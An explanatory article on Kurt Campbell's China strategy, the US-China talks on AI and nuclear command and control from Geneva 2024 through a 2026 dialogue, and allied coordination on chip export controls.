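# Kurt Campbell on US-China AI talks, military AI and allied chip policy

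## Kurt Campbell's career and his view of competition with China

Kurt Campbell is an American diplomat and Asia specialist. He served President Joe Biden as White House coordinator for the Indo-Pacific from 2021 to 2024 and then, until January 2025, as Deputy Secretary of State, the department's second-ranking post. During those years the United States restricted sales of the most powerful AI hardware to China, and the two governments held their first meeting on AI risks in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Campbell treats AI as one part of a long competition with China. He wants the United States to compete hard while keeping communication channels open so that the rivalry does not become war, a policy known as managed competition.

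An export control is a rule that bans, or requires a license for, the sale of listed goods or technology to named countries or firms, or for named uses. Advanced chips are the processors, such as Nvidia's data-center chips, that companies use to train and run large AI models. In October 2022, the Biden administration issued its main controls on selling these chips to China.

Campbell was in office for all of this, but he was not the administration's lead official on AI. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *China Strategy Initiative Launch Event* (2024), held on June 24, he gave the keynote, on keeping American attention fixed on the Indo-Pacific. The session on AI went to two National Security Council officials, Tarun Chhabra and Maher Bitar. Campbell discussed AI only in a few sentences, in reply to a question about contacts between the US and Chinese militaries. His other remarks on AI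 are mostly as short, and they can be understood only in light of the wider strategy he had worked out before taking office.

### Career

The *Opening Statement of Dr. Kurt Campbell* (2023), given at his Senate confirmation hearing, traces his career from the Navy through the Treasury, the Pentagon and the National Security Council to the State Department. Between government posts he worked in think tanks, and in 2007 he co-founded one, the Center for a New American Security. From 2009 to 2013 he was Assistant Secretary of State for East Asian and Pacific Affairs and an architect of the Obama administration's "pivot", an attempt to move American attention and resources toward Asia. Robert Blackwill and Richard Fontaine later wrote a book that judged the pivot a failure. Campbell replied at the Council on Foreign Relations that they had given too little weight to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan,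 but he conceded that officials had presented the policy badly and let people think the United States was turning away from Europe.

He left government in 2013 and founded The Asia Group, a firm that advises companies on business and politics in Asia. He was its chairman when he wrote the two essays that set out his China strategy. Biden then made him the first Indo-Pacific coordinator. In that post he worked on AUKUS, the security pact with Australia and Britain, and on the Quad, which joins the United States with Japan, India and Australia. In his statement to the Senate in December 2023, he listed "the evolution of emerging technologies" among the world's challenges but did not name AI. After the Biden administration ended, he returned to The Asia Group and continued to argue publicly for closer work with allies, for instance in The Burn Bag Podcast's *Veteran U.S. Diplomat Dr. Kurt Campbell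 on Tariffs, the China Challenge*.

### From engagement to coexistence

For about four decades, American governments of both parties pursued engagement with China, expecting trade and diplomacy to make the country gradually more liberal at home and more content with the American-led order abroad. In *The China Reckoning* (2018), Campbell and Ely Ratner, who later ran Asia policy at the Pentagon, argued that economic liberalization had not led to political openness and that Beijing had not accepted a security order under American leadership. They blamed a misplaced confidence that Washington could "mold China to the United States' liking", a phrase quoted in ChinaFile's *Is American Policy toward China Due for a ‘Reckoning’?*

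The Chinese scholar Wang Jisi replied dryly in the German Marshall Fund's *Did America Get China Wrong?* that Americans had held the same belief about Egypt, Venezuela and South Vietnam. But he agreed with the advice that Washington should pay more attention to its own power and expect less from its influence over others.

Campbell wrote a further essay, on what should replace engagement, with Jake Sullivan, later Biden's national security adviser. In *Competition Without Catastrophe*, Campbell and Sullivan (2019) warned the critics of engagement, who had just won the argument, that trying to force Beijing to capitulate or collapse was based on the same assumption as engagement, that American policy could transform China, but used pressure instead of trade. They described competition as "a condition to be managed rather than a problem to be solved" and proposed aiming for a steady state of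 "clear-eyed coexistence" on terms that favor American interests and values.

Campbell and Sullivan devote much of their case to arguing that the Cold War is a poor guide to competition with China. No American adversary in the twentieth century, including the Soviet Union, reached 60 percent of US GDP. China passed that mark in 2014, and when they wrote, its economy was already a quarter larger than the American one by purchasing power. It was also the top trading partner of more than two-thirds of the world's countries. George Kennan, the diplomat who first set out the strategy of containment, could predict that the Soviet system would decay from within. Campbell and Sullivan saw no basis for predicting the same of China, partly because the Communist Party was combining AI with mass surveillance, making it hard for citizens to organize for reform, let alone revolution.

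They also rejected the opposite course, a "grand bargain" that would concede China a sphere of influence in Asia. It would turn allies into bargaining chips, and a stronger China would probably break it.

### What the 2019 essay proposed on technology

Campbell and Sullivan put investment ahead of restriction. They called American domestic policy the most decisive factor in the economic competition. They wanted far more public money for basic science, clean energy, biotechnology, AI and computing power, and immigration rules that would preserve the American advantage in skills. They accepted that Washington would also need "some enhanced restrictions" on technology trade and investment in both directions, but wanted these imposed "selectively rather than wholesale", restricting technologies critical to national security and human rights and allowing regular trade in the rest.

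They thought even narrow curbs required consultation with industry and other governments. Otherwise the United States could break up the global technology system from which it draws talent and ideas, and if it overreached, it could drive other countries toward China. Their cautionary example was the first Trump administration's campaign to keep the Chinese company Huawei out of other countries' 5G networks, in which Washington acted largely alone. More governments might have considered other suppliers if Washington had worked with allies beforehand and perhaps set up a joint lending scheme to subsidize rival equipment.

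This test is hard to apply to chips, which Campbell and Sullivan did not discuss, because the same processor can train a model for a hospital or for a weapons laboratory. An official who fully agrees with them about selectivity still has to decide whether such a processor is critical to national security and, if it is, how much ordinary commerce to give up.

The essay contains less about AI and military risk than one might expect from a co-author who was in office for the Geneva talks. Campbell and Sullivan named space and cyberspace as the new domains that raised the risk of escalation. They wanted agreements "in every military domain" at least as formal and detailed as the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which set rules to keep American and Soviet ships from misreading each other. They also wanted more channels for each side to quickly clarify the other's intentions during an incident.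 They acknowledged that Beijing had resisted because Chinese leaders feared such channels would embolden the United States and require them to give officers in the field too much authority.

AI and autonomous weapons appear in the section on political values, alongside biotechnology and gene-edited humans. The two authors foresaw a struggle to define appropriate conduct and then "pressure laggards to get in line", and they urged Washington to start shaping the debate at once. They proposed setting norms but did not lay out a plan to negotiate with Beijing over military AI. They also favored more unmanned weapons, including underwater vehicles and long-range strike aircraft flown from carriers, which they expected to deter China at lower cost and reduce the risk of collision and miscalculation.

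### The order of priorities in office

In the essay, Campbell and Sullivan also argued that Washington had usually tried to cooperate first and compete second, while Beijing did the reverse and could use American eagerness to cooperate as leverage. They therefore advised the United States to lead with competition, follow with offers of cooperation, and refuse to trade concessions on American interests for Chinese help on global problems.

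Campbell described the Biden administration's record in much the same order at the China Town Hall of April 9, 2024, an annual public event of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2024). He began with investment at home in semiconductors, AI, quantum computing, synthetic biology and robotics, a field he called "the high ground for national power and strategic competition". He then discussed work with allies to maintain what he calls the operating system of the Indo-Pacific, the rules and habits under which the region has grown rich. He turned next to engagement with China, which he presented as built on the other two. So he treats AI as a source of national strength before he treats it as a subject for diplomacy.

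At the same event, Stephen Orlins, the committee's president, asked whether the two governments were stretching "national security" to cover too much. Campbell described the administration's approach as high fences around small yards, meaning strict controls on a short list of technologies, and included AI and chips because of their possible military uses. His emphasis had shifted somewhat since 2019, when he and Sullivan warned mainly against overreach. In ChinaTalk's *Kurt Campbell on Grand Strategy*, a fall 2023 interview, Jordan Schneider asked whether he was more afraid of controls that were too tight or too loose. Campbell said the matter was complicated, but that he "would probably be more worried about too loose". He added that people still disagreed about how well such limits work, and that the most important steps were about "running faster".

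Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister, defended an idea close to Campbell's in *Managed Strategic Competition* (Foreign Policy, 2021), arguing that both powers would probably find unmanaged competition too dangerous to keep up for long.

### Pottinger's objection

Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, thinks managing competition is the wrong goal. Speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations a little after Campbell's keynote, he said that "managing a competition sounds a lot like the 1970s détente policies", the attempt to ease tension with Moscow, which in his view failed. He thinks the United States should try to win by persuading Beijing that it can win neither a hot war nor the cold war he believes China is already waging. He suggested that Chinese leaders who accepted this might eventually give way to a different form of government,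 but denied that he was calling for regime change. That denial is somewhat in tension with ChinaTalk's *What’s the Endgame for US-China?*, in which he and the former congressman Mike Gallagher describe a victory that includes the Chinese people exploring new models of governance.

The Biden administration sent five cabinet officers to China in 2023. Pottinger argued that since those visits began, Beijing had greatly increased its support for Russia's war in Ukraine, received delegations from Hamas and backed Iran. He concluded that the visits had signaled weakness. He still wanted frequent talks between the presidents, because only Xi Jinping can make consequential decisions in the Chinese system.

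Campbell and Sullivan had answered part of this five years earlier. They wrote that if the Chinese state does collapse, the cause will probably be internal rather than American pressure. A policy that relies on pressure to cause collapse therefore raises the risk of war for a result it probably cannot achieve. Campbell, whose first book was a study of Soviet policy in southern Africa, gave another reason for doubt on ChinaTalk. He said that by the 1970s and 1980s, people inside the Soviet regime knew they were missing their five-year plans and failing to innovate. He saw no such awareness of decline among China's leaders, who in his view believe their time has come. Pottinger's strategy requires those leaders to conclude that they are losing, and Campbell's account suggests they are far from doing so.

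The two authors wanted competition to come first and cooperation to follow, so détente isn't quite the right name for their proposal either. Elbridge Colby, another veteran of the first Trump administration, was more willing to accept the term. On the same panel at the Council on Foreign Relations, he argued for détente from a position of military strength and called the pursuit of victory far too dangerous. He disagreed with Campbell about Taiwan, where he thought Campbell was too relaxed about the chance of an early Chinese attack.

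China's help for Russia is harder to explain away, and Campbell did not try to do so. In April he had told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that Russia, with Chinese help, had almost completely retooled its forces. Rush Doshi, who had worked under Campbell at the White House and was moderating the panel, gave the most direct reply to Pottinger. Doshi said officials used the diplomacy to explain that their competitive measures had limits and did not aim to destroy the Chinese economy or bring down the regime, which allowed them to take more such measures. He said the diplomacy was never meant to change China. In *What Does America Want From China?*, by Doshi, Weiss and colleagues, he warned that Pottinger and Gallagher's alternative risked "runaway escalation". These are Doshi's arguments, though they fit the 2019 essay well.

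If talks under managed competition need not change what Beijing does, it is hard to tell when they have failed. Campbell and Sullivan had complained that "strategic competition" left unclear what it would mean to win. Coexistence on "favorable" terms is only a partial answer, because it sets no standard for how favorable the terms must be. Bonny Lin, a former Pentagon official on the panel, thought that rough parity would give China more freedom to act, and that Beijing should see a significant American advantage.

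The choice of goal affects AI policy. A government that seeks coexistence can restrict chips with military uses, tell Beijing where the restrictions end, and discuss the danger of accidents while they are in place. A government that seeks victory has less reason to limit its restrictions to those chips, and it may well see official talks on AI risk as the kind of diplomacy that Pottinger believes Beijing takes for weakness.

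## Talks with China about AI risk and military AI

The official talks on AI grew out of a meeting between Biden and Xi Jinping at Woodside, California, in November 2023. The two presidents agreed that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI systems, but they did not say what the discussions should produce. Xi also agreed to resume senior military contacts, most of which China had cut off in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan.

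Officials took six months to arrange a first session, and in the meantime the United States made its main nuclear request publicly. On May 2, 2024, Paul Dean of the State Department said the United States would welcome a declaration from China and Russia that autonomous AI would have no part in decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. Britain and France already shared the American position.

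### The Geneva meeting

The delegations met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Two technology specialists led the American side: Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Campbell was Center's superior but did not lead the talks. Yang Tao, a diplomat who handled relations with the United States as head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led a delegation that included officials from several technology and economic agencies.

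The two sides issued no joint statement. The Americans said they had described their approach to AI safety and raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI and protested American technology restrictions, which Chhabra later said were not up for negotiation.

The Washington Times (2024) described more specific American aims for military AI. The United States wanted the two countries to work out a "risk hierarchy" separating more dangerous military uses from less dangerous ones, and to exchange information on how each military tests its AI systems and confirms that they work as intended. It also wanted China to commit to keeping humans in the loop in nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and systems through which leaders receive warning of an attack and order or withhold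 the use of nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks produced no agreement on any of these points, and the two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

### Campbell's remarks in June 2024

Campbell made his fullest known comment on AI and military risk at the Council on Foreign Relations on June 24, six weeks after the Geneva talks. An official from the Joint Staff asked what the administration wanted from contacts with the Chinese military after forty years of on-and-off contact. Campbell wanted a few focused, high-level meetings and mechanisms for handling a crisis. He hoped the two sides would eventually discuss doctrine, meaning how each expects to use its forces.

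Campbell said the United States had sought a strategic dialogue on nuclear weapons for years, and China had avoided any discussion that might imply a limit on its growing arsenal. But he thought Beijing might be willing to talk about other nuclear issues. He said the two governments had held an initial discussion on AI, and that both understood "on some level" some of the challenges AI poses to military command and control, "particularly in the nuclear arena".

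The claim is modest, since two governments can both see a danger and still disagree about what to do. But it may help explain why AI looked like a promising subject to him. Talks about keeping AI out of launch decisions would not require China to stop expanding its nuclear arsenal, which the Pentagon estimated in 2023 at more than 500 warheads and expected to exceed 1,000 by 2030.

### How AI could make a nuclear crisis more dangerous

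Campbell did not explain the danger he had in mind, but specialists have described several ways it could arise, including a false warning. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for a launch of American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false, partly because the system showed only five missiles and he expected a real attack to involve far more. A modern AI system might sort such signals better than the Soviet software. But nobody has data from a real nuclear attack, so engineers would have to train the system largely on simulations and tests, and they could not be sure how it would treat a signal unlike any in its training data.

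Such an error is harder to catch when leaders have little time. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and China, and a president might have ten minutes or less to decide on a response. Faster analysis could give leaders more of that time to think, but it could also leave them with less if each side expected the other to act at machine speed and prepared to act sooner itself.

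People may also trust a machine too much, especially under pressure. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British aircraft and a US Navy fighter, killing three airmen, after the system classified the planes as hostile missiles. Human operators were present in both cases. Requiring a person in the loop therefore gives limited protection if that person cannot independently check the computer's output.

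AI could also make weapons more vulnerable to attack. China relies partly on mobile launchers and submarines, which survive because an enemy cannot find them. The Washington Times cited testimony to a congressional commission that AI could make both easier to track by processing large amounts of sensor data. It added that Chinese military writings have raised the same concern. A government that feared losing its missiles in a first strike would have a reason to launch them earlier in a crisis, even without a computer error.

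These dangers are hard to cover with a single rule because AI could enter the process at many points before a leader decides anything. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, and many ordinary military networks and sensors feed into them or could. An AI tool that a military bought for routine surveillance might affect the information that reaches a president.

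Analysts disagree about how strongly competition is driving military adoption of AI. *AI and nuclear command control and communications P5 perspectives* (2024) reports that the five nuclear-weapons states that are permanent members of the UN Security Council already use older AI techniques in these systems, and that fear of falling behind could push them to add newer models before anyone has verified their reliability. A 2021 paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the think tank Campbell co-founded, compared military adoption of AI to the fairly routine adoption of computers and networks, though it still proposed confidence-building measures, including some for nuclear operations. Even routine adoption carries risk, because an unreliable model could enter a warning system as easily through an ordinary software upgrade as through a race.

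### Channels that work in a crisis

Campbell argued for talking to the Chinese military because, as he told the Council on Foreign Relations, inadvertence and miscalculation were the biggest near-term risk. This argument did not depend on AI. His example was the EP-3 crisis of 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for eleven days.

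Both governments treated that collision as an isolated event. Campbell doubted that they could do so again, because the two militaries now deploy more forces near each other and keep them on higher alert. Another collision could therefore set off a chain of reactions that neither government intended. He wanted the officers who would handle such an incident to know each other and have a way to talk before it happened.

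American officials had built such channels before, but Campbell said that in past crises phones had rung in empty rooms. Similarly, after the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary, Lloyd Austin. Campbell wanted channels with "institutional viability" rather than "elements of public diplomacy which have no utility in a crisis". Of the channels the administration was building, he said, "I'm not sure whether in a crisis they will be decisive."

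The problem Campbell described is more political than technical because, as he and Sullivan noted in 2019, Beijing is wary of giving officers in the field much authority. If a Chinese officer needs Beijing's permission to answer a call, a better telephone line will not help much. AI could make the delay more harmful by shortening the time in which a call would be useful.

Campbell had sounded more hopeful twelve days earlier at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. According to Breaking Defense, he said the two countries had taken "substantial steps" since Woodside and that renewed military contacts would "bear fruit in the next little while". He believed China also wanted to prevent misunderstandings. He based this partly on meetings that he and Jon Finer, the deputy national security adviser, had held in late May with China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu. He also thought Beijing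 was mainly concerned about its economy and wanted to reassure investors.

At the Council on Foreign Relations, Campbell predicted that Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Indo-Pacific, would speak with a Chinese counterpart at some point in 2025. The contact came sooner, in September 2024, when Paparo held a video call with the head of China's Southern Theater Command. The call was progress compared with the previous two years, but it was scheduled and took place on a quiet day. Campbell's central doubt remains, because only an actual emergency can show whether someone will answer.

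### The Lima statement

On June 24 Chhabra gave a less encouraging account of the Geneva talks than Campbell had. He repeated the American position that autonomous systems should not get near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. According to The Washington Times, he said China did not agree. He still defended the talks as a place to exchange views on risk and a channel that might one day be needed.

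On November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also called for prudence and responsibility in developing military AI. Xi accepted a version of the position that his government, by Chhabra's account, had rejected in the spring.

The change fits what Campbell had said in June. Beijing still refused to discuss the size of its arsenal, but it was willing to take a position on another nuclear issue. American officials had asked for this in public and at Geneva, and they eventually got much of it, which suggests that China's first answer in such talks is not necessarily final.

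It is much less clear that the talks caused the change. CEPA's *China the US and averting nuclear gotterdammerung* called the agreement a surprise and treated it as a sign that Vladimir Putin's nuclear threats had shaken Beijing. If so, Xi may have been responding more to Russia than to anything American diplomats had said. Biden also had two months left in office and Donald Trump had just won the presidential election, so Xi may also have wanted to appear responsible before dealing with a new administration. Chinese leaders have not explained the decision publicly, so outsiders can only guess how much each reason mattered.

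Xi may also have given up little by promising that humans would decide on a launch, since Beijing may have had no plan to automate one. CEPA pointed out that a US Defense Intelligence Agency report on rival nuclear forces, published that October, did not mention AI in its pages on China. Still, a public promise could make it harder for a later Chinese official to propose automating launches, or for a Russian one to argue that no other nuclear power objects. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic launch system, known as "Dead Hand" or Perimeter, which reportedly remains in use.

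The Lima wording is also narrower than American policy. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Lima statement covers the decision itself but does not mention the warning systems and sensors that inform it. A false alarm would begin in those systems, and a leader misled by faulty software could order a strike without breaking the promise. The statement also provides no means of checking whether either side is complying.

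### Senator Risch's objection

James Risch of Idaho, the senior Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee while Campbell was deputy secretary, thought the administration ignored a drawback of dialogue. In the committee's hearings with Campbell, he argued that China uses working groups to constrain American policy. On this view, officials who value a working group will hesitate to do anything that might lead Beijing to cancel it. He cited China's suspension of arms control talks. The two governments had held a rare session on arms control in November 2023, but Beijing halted the talks in July 2024 and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan.

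Beijing's suspension of nuclear talks is good evidence for part of Campbell's case. It shows that Beijing sees these talks as a favor it can withdraw, while Campbell regarded them as useful to both sides at all times. It also supports his worry that China wouldn't answer calls in a crisis, because a government that stops talking when it is angry may do the same in an emergency, when it will probably be angrier.

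It is weaker evidence that the method works, because Washington went on selling arms to Taiwan despite the threat to end a dialogue. Chhabra's refusal to negotiate technology controls in the AI talks suggests the same. Still, this kind of pressure is hard to observe, because the public record rarely shows when an official postpones a measure to protect an upcoming meeting. Risch's concern was partly about such decisions.

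Campbell's June 2024 remarks answer some of this. He said the administration kept its dialogues narrow and shared both its goals and the results with key members of Congress and partner governments. That would make it harder for officials to trade away a policy in private. In one appearance at the Stimson Center, he both praised the new contacts and defended restrictions on China's access to certain technologies. He wanted the talks to reduce misunderstanding and never claimed they would make China friendlier. A skeptic of Chinese intentions can accept that aim while doubting that Beijing will cooperate.

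### The 2026 dialogue

The second Trump administration revived the subject at a higher level. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to begin a new round of talks on AI safety. Former American officials told Chow that such talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's AI advances and vulnerabilities. This reason is more self-interested than Campbell's, and it holds even if Beijing never makes a concession.

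The dialogue has met at least once, on September 20 in New York, where Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed trade and AI, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. Security and technology officials had led the US side at Geneva, but the Treasury Secretary led this meeting, and AI shared the agenda with tariffs. Bessent has more direct access to the president than Chhabra or Center had. But the arrangement could also make AI safety easier to bargain over, and Beijing could suspend the dialogue in a trade dispute, much as it suspended the arms control talks.

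Xi visited Washington later that week, and the two governments announced a standing dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The governments scheduled the next exchange for November. ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that they separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

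The memorandum is closer to what Campbell sought in 2024, when he was thinking mainly of ships, aircraft and the officers who command them. Bessent described the AI channel in a November speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which had hosted Campbell's town hall two years earlier. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said the channel would let either government promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents. Such an incident might begin at a company and not involve the military.

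Campbell does not appear to have commented publicly on the new dialogue, but his 2024 test still applies, and so far the channel does not clearly pass it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on November 17, before the next round, that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A warning that an AI system is spreading or attacking networks would be of little use if it reached an office with no authority to act.

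Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen two days later. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. But after returning from the summit, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

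As Bessent described it, this goes well beyond Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is also looser, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it, as the Patriot crews in Iraq were.

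## Chip export controls and the effort to bring allies along

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office that writes and enforces most American export controls, restricted both the chips China could buy and the machines it could use to make its own. Either restriction would have been much weaker alone. If Chinese companies had been unable to buy advanced chips but could still buy the equipment, they would have had a strong reason to build factories to replace the imports.

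BIS required a license to ship China any processor that reached both a limit on computing speed and a limit on how fast it exchanged data with other chips. The second limit mattered because companies train large AI models on thousands of processors working together. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for this work, reached both limits. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange test, which brought the A800 under the controls.

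The equipment rules applied to Chinese factories that could make advanced processors and memory chips. American companies needed a license to supply those factories, and American citizens and residents needed one to help run them. Gregory Allen (2025), in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told a Senate subcommittee that toolmakers had previously helped Chinese customers plan factories, install machines and fix production problems. They may still do so for factories that make older kinds of chips.

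### Why the equipment rules needed Japan and the Netherlands

Lam Research in California and Tokyo Electron in Japan both make machines that etch circuits into silicon wafers. If the United States stops Lam from selling them to a Chinese factory but Japan lets Tokyo Electron continue, the factory buys from Tokyo Electron instead, and Lam loses revenue it could have spent on research.

The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for advanced lithography machines, which print the circuit pattern on the wafer, so there was no major American seller to restrict. The first Trump administration had persuaded the Dutch government to keep ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, out of China. But ASML could still sell China an older type, which uses deep ultraviolet light and can also make fairly advanced chips.

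The Biden administration issued its chip export controls before it had an agreement with Japan or the Netherlands. American companies therefore took the first losses while diplomats tried to persuade both governments to adopt similar controls.

Trade figures suggest the concern about lost sales was reasonable. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that American exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $4.2 billion in 2024. According to Allen, China remained a growing market for equipment exports over roughly the same period. The American figures leave out sales that US firms made through other countries, so they probably overstate how much business those firms lost.

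### Campbell's part in the negotiations

Biden raised the controls with Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, in Washington on January 13, 2023. Campbell, then the White House coordinator for the Indo-Pacific, spoke about their discussion four days later at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He said Kishida was studying the matter carefully and would respond "appropriately", Malay Mail reported. Campbell called the consultations "very productive".

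Japan's ambassador, Koji Tomita, was more guarded at the same event. He said the issue was complicated and required work with industry, though he expected solid progress within weeks. The Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, visited the White House that day, just after his government's top trade official had said the Netherlands would not summarily accept the American restrictions.

Japan and the Netherlands both adopted their own controls that year. Japan began requiring licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July, and the Dutch began requiring them for ASML's more capable deep ultraviolet machines in September. Neither government named China as the target.

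Campbell's known role in this was alliance diplomacy. BIS wrote the rules, while Sullivan and his technology staff at the National Security Council, including Chhabra, shaped the policy behind them. Nothing public shows that Campbell chose the thresholds or drafted the terms for Japan, and the Netherlands lay outside the region he coordinated. Outsiders cannot tell how much his work influenced Kishida's decision.

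### How Campbell justified the restrictions

In September 2022, Sullivan said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in critical technologies. When ChinaTalk asked Campbell a year later whether this was still the policy, he said it was, but described it more mildly, as keeping a competitive edge "where possible" and partly with allies.

Huawei had just released a phone with a Chinese-made chip more advanced than many people thought the controls would allow, and the interviewer asked Campbell how he would define success. Campbell said the answer differed by technology. The purpose was to keep some American inventions from strengthening China's military and security services, a task he said would be "challenging under the best of circumstances". He did not offer a way to measure whether the policy was working.

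Campbell defended the "small yard and high fence" policy to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in April 2024, saying the restrictions focused on dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Orlins, his host, asked whether the two governments could negotiate lists of goods and investments that would always be allowed. Campbell preferred to give companies private guidance about what might cause trouble, although a public list would have made it easier for outsiders to check whether the restrictions stayed narrow. He thought companies understood the limits much better than before.

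That June, at the Stimson Center, he said American tariffs and other restrictions were not meant "to somehow limit Chinese economic growth", as Breaking Defense reported. This is believable as the overall aim, since most trade continued, but less so for the chip industry. The Congressional Research Service lists slowing China's effort to build a self-sufficient chip industry among the purposes of the controls, and Beijing regards that industry as essential to future growth.

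Campbell also worried about American expertise reaching China through universities. According to NDTV, he said on June 24, 2024, that too few Americans were studying science and technology and that the United States should recruit more foreign students in those fields from India, not China. He welcomed more Chinese students in the humanities and social sciences, but not in "particle physics". Nearly 290,000 Chinese students were enrolled at American institutions in 2022–23. The PIE News reported that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times accused him of "revealing US racism".

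Campbell's remark expressed a preference rather than a new visa rule, but it was much less selective than the small yard. It separated students by nationality and broad field of study, while a chip threshold separates products by what they can do. In 2019 he and Sullivan had wanted immigration rules that preserved America's advantage in skills. India could supply many students, but a university that turned away a talented Chinese physicist would still lose that person's work.

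### American technology in other countries

At a July 2024 hearing, senators pressed Campbell about the Gulf states, which wanted American AI technology while keeping close ties with China. He replied that when American technology or a security commitment was at stake, "I am afraid it is a binary choice". Washington usually tells its partners that it is not asking them to choose between the United States and China.

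The written answers submitted in his name were less definite. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Strategic Competition with the PRC* (2025) records that Senator James Risch asked what steps were keeping American technology from China as Microsoft worked with G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. The answer was that the United States had discussed G42's Chinese connections and the necessary safeguards with the Emiratis, and was still evaluating them. It did not specify the safeguards.

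Senator Ben Cardin, by contrast, feared that developing countries shut out of American AI would turn to China, as many had turned to Huawei for telecommunications. The written answer cited $100 million in combined commitments from companies and the State Department to bring AI to those countries. The two senators' concerns conflict, because every data center built abroad with American chips may win a partner but is also another place where China might obtain computing power.

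### A yard that kept growing

After 2022, BIS added controls almost every year. In December 2024 it placed 140 more Chinese entities on its list of restricted buyers and extended the controls to the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need. On January 15, 2025, five days before Biden left office, it published the AI Diffusion Rule, which set terms for selling advanced chips worldwide. The rule exempted 18 partner countries, limited how much computing power could go to most others, and made refusal the default for license applications to export to China, Russia and North Korea.

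Some of this growth kept the original limits effective. Nvidia and AMD repeatedly designed chips to fall just below the thresholds. Chinese companies also found ways around the list of restricted buyers. In November 2020 Huawei sold its phone brand Honor to a consortium backed by the Chinese government, and reportedly moved some of its researchers and advanced technology there. BIS never listed Honor, so the company could buy American technology again after the sale.

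The Diffusion Rule is harder to defend as maintenance. It still covered a fairly narrow range of technology, but it would have brought most of the world's governments and data-center companies under an American licensing system. Campbell and Sullivan had warned in 2019 that overreach could drive other countries toward China, and this rule carried that risk. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it.

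### What the controls cost allies

American officials asked Japanese and Dutch companies to give up sales in a very large market without offering a fund to cover the losses. The closest thing in the July 2024 written answers is a technology fund under the CHIPS Act, the American law that subsidizes chip production. That fund was meant to diversify supply chains and train workers, and it did not compensate toolmakers.

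South Korea had less say than Japan or the Netherlands. The December 2024 rules applied to foreign-made products that depended on American technology, so they covered South Korean companies operating in China. The rules exempted toolmakers in Japan and the Netherlands, whose governments had their own controls. The exemption rewarded cooperation, but it also showed other allies that Washington might act without their agreement.

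Allen suggests the losses may be smaller than they look, because demand for equipment ultimately depends on the world's demand for chips. If China cannot buy advanced machines, factories elsewhere will buy more of them to make the chips customers still want. He cites ASML's chief financial officer, who made much the same point to investors in July 2024. The argument applies better to a company with customers worldwide than to one that built its business around China, and the new orders may take years to arrive.

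### Stockpiles and Chinese substitutes

The months between the first reports of a deal with the allies and the start of the allies' controls gave Chinese factories time and reason to stockpile chipmaking machines. ASML reported that China accounted for 46 percent of its machine sales in the third quarter of 2023, up from 24 percent in the second. Some of those machines were for older chips, which China was producing in growing numbers anyway, so the increase is only a rough measure of stockpiling.

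Critics also argue that the controls pushed China to develop the industry they were supposed to slow. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says they "turbocharged" China's drive for technological self-reliance. Campbell had heard a version of this argument from Xi Jinping at the Bali summit in November 2022, a month after the chip rules. He recalled that Xi brought up the Soviet Union's withdrawal of machinery from China under Mao, which he took to mean that China would overcome any attempt to withhold technology. A critic named Kuo, quoted by The Daily Northwestern (2024) after Campbell's April talk, predicted that Americans would come to see the restrictions as "a colossal mistake".

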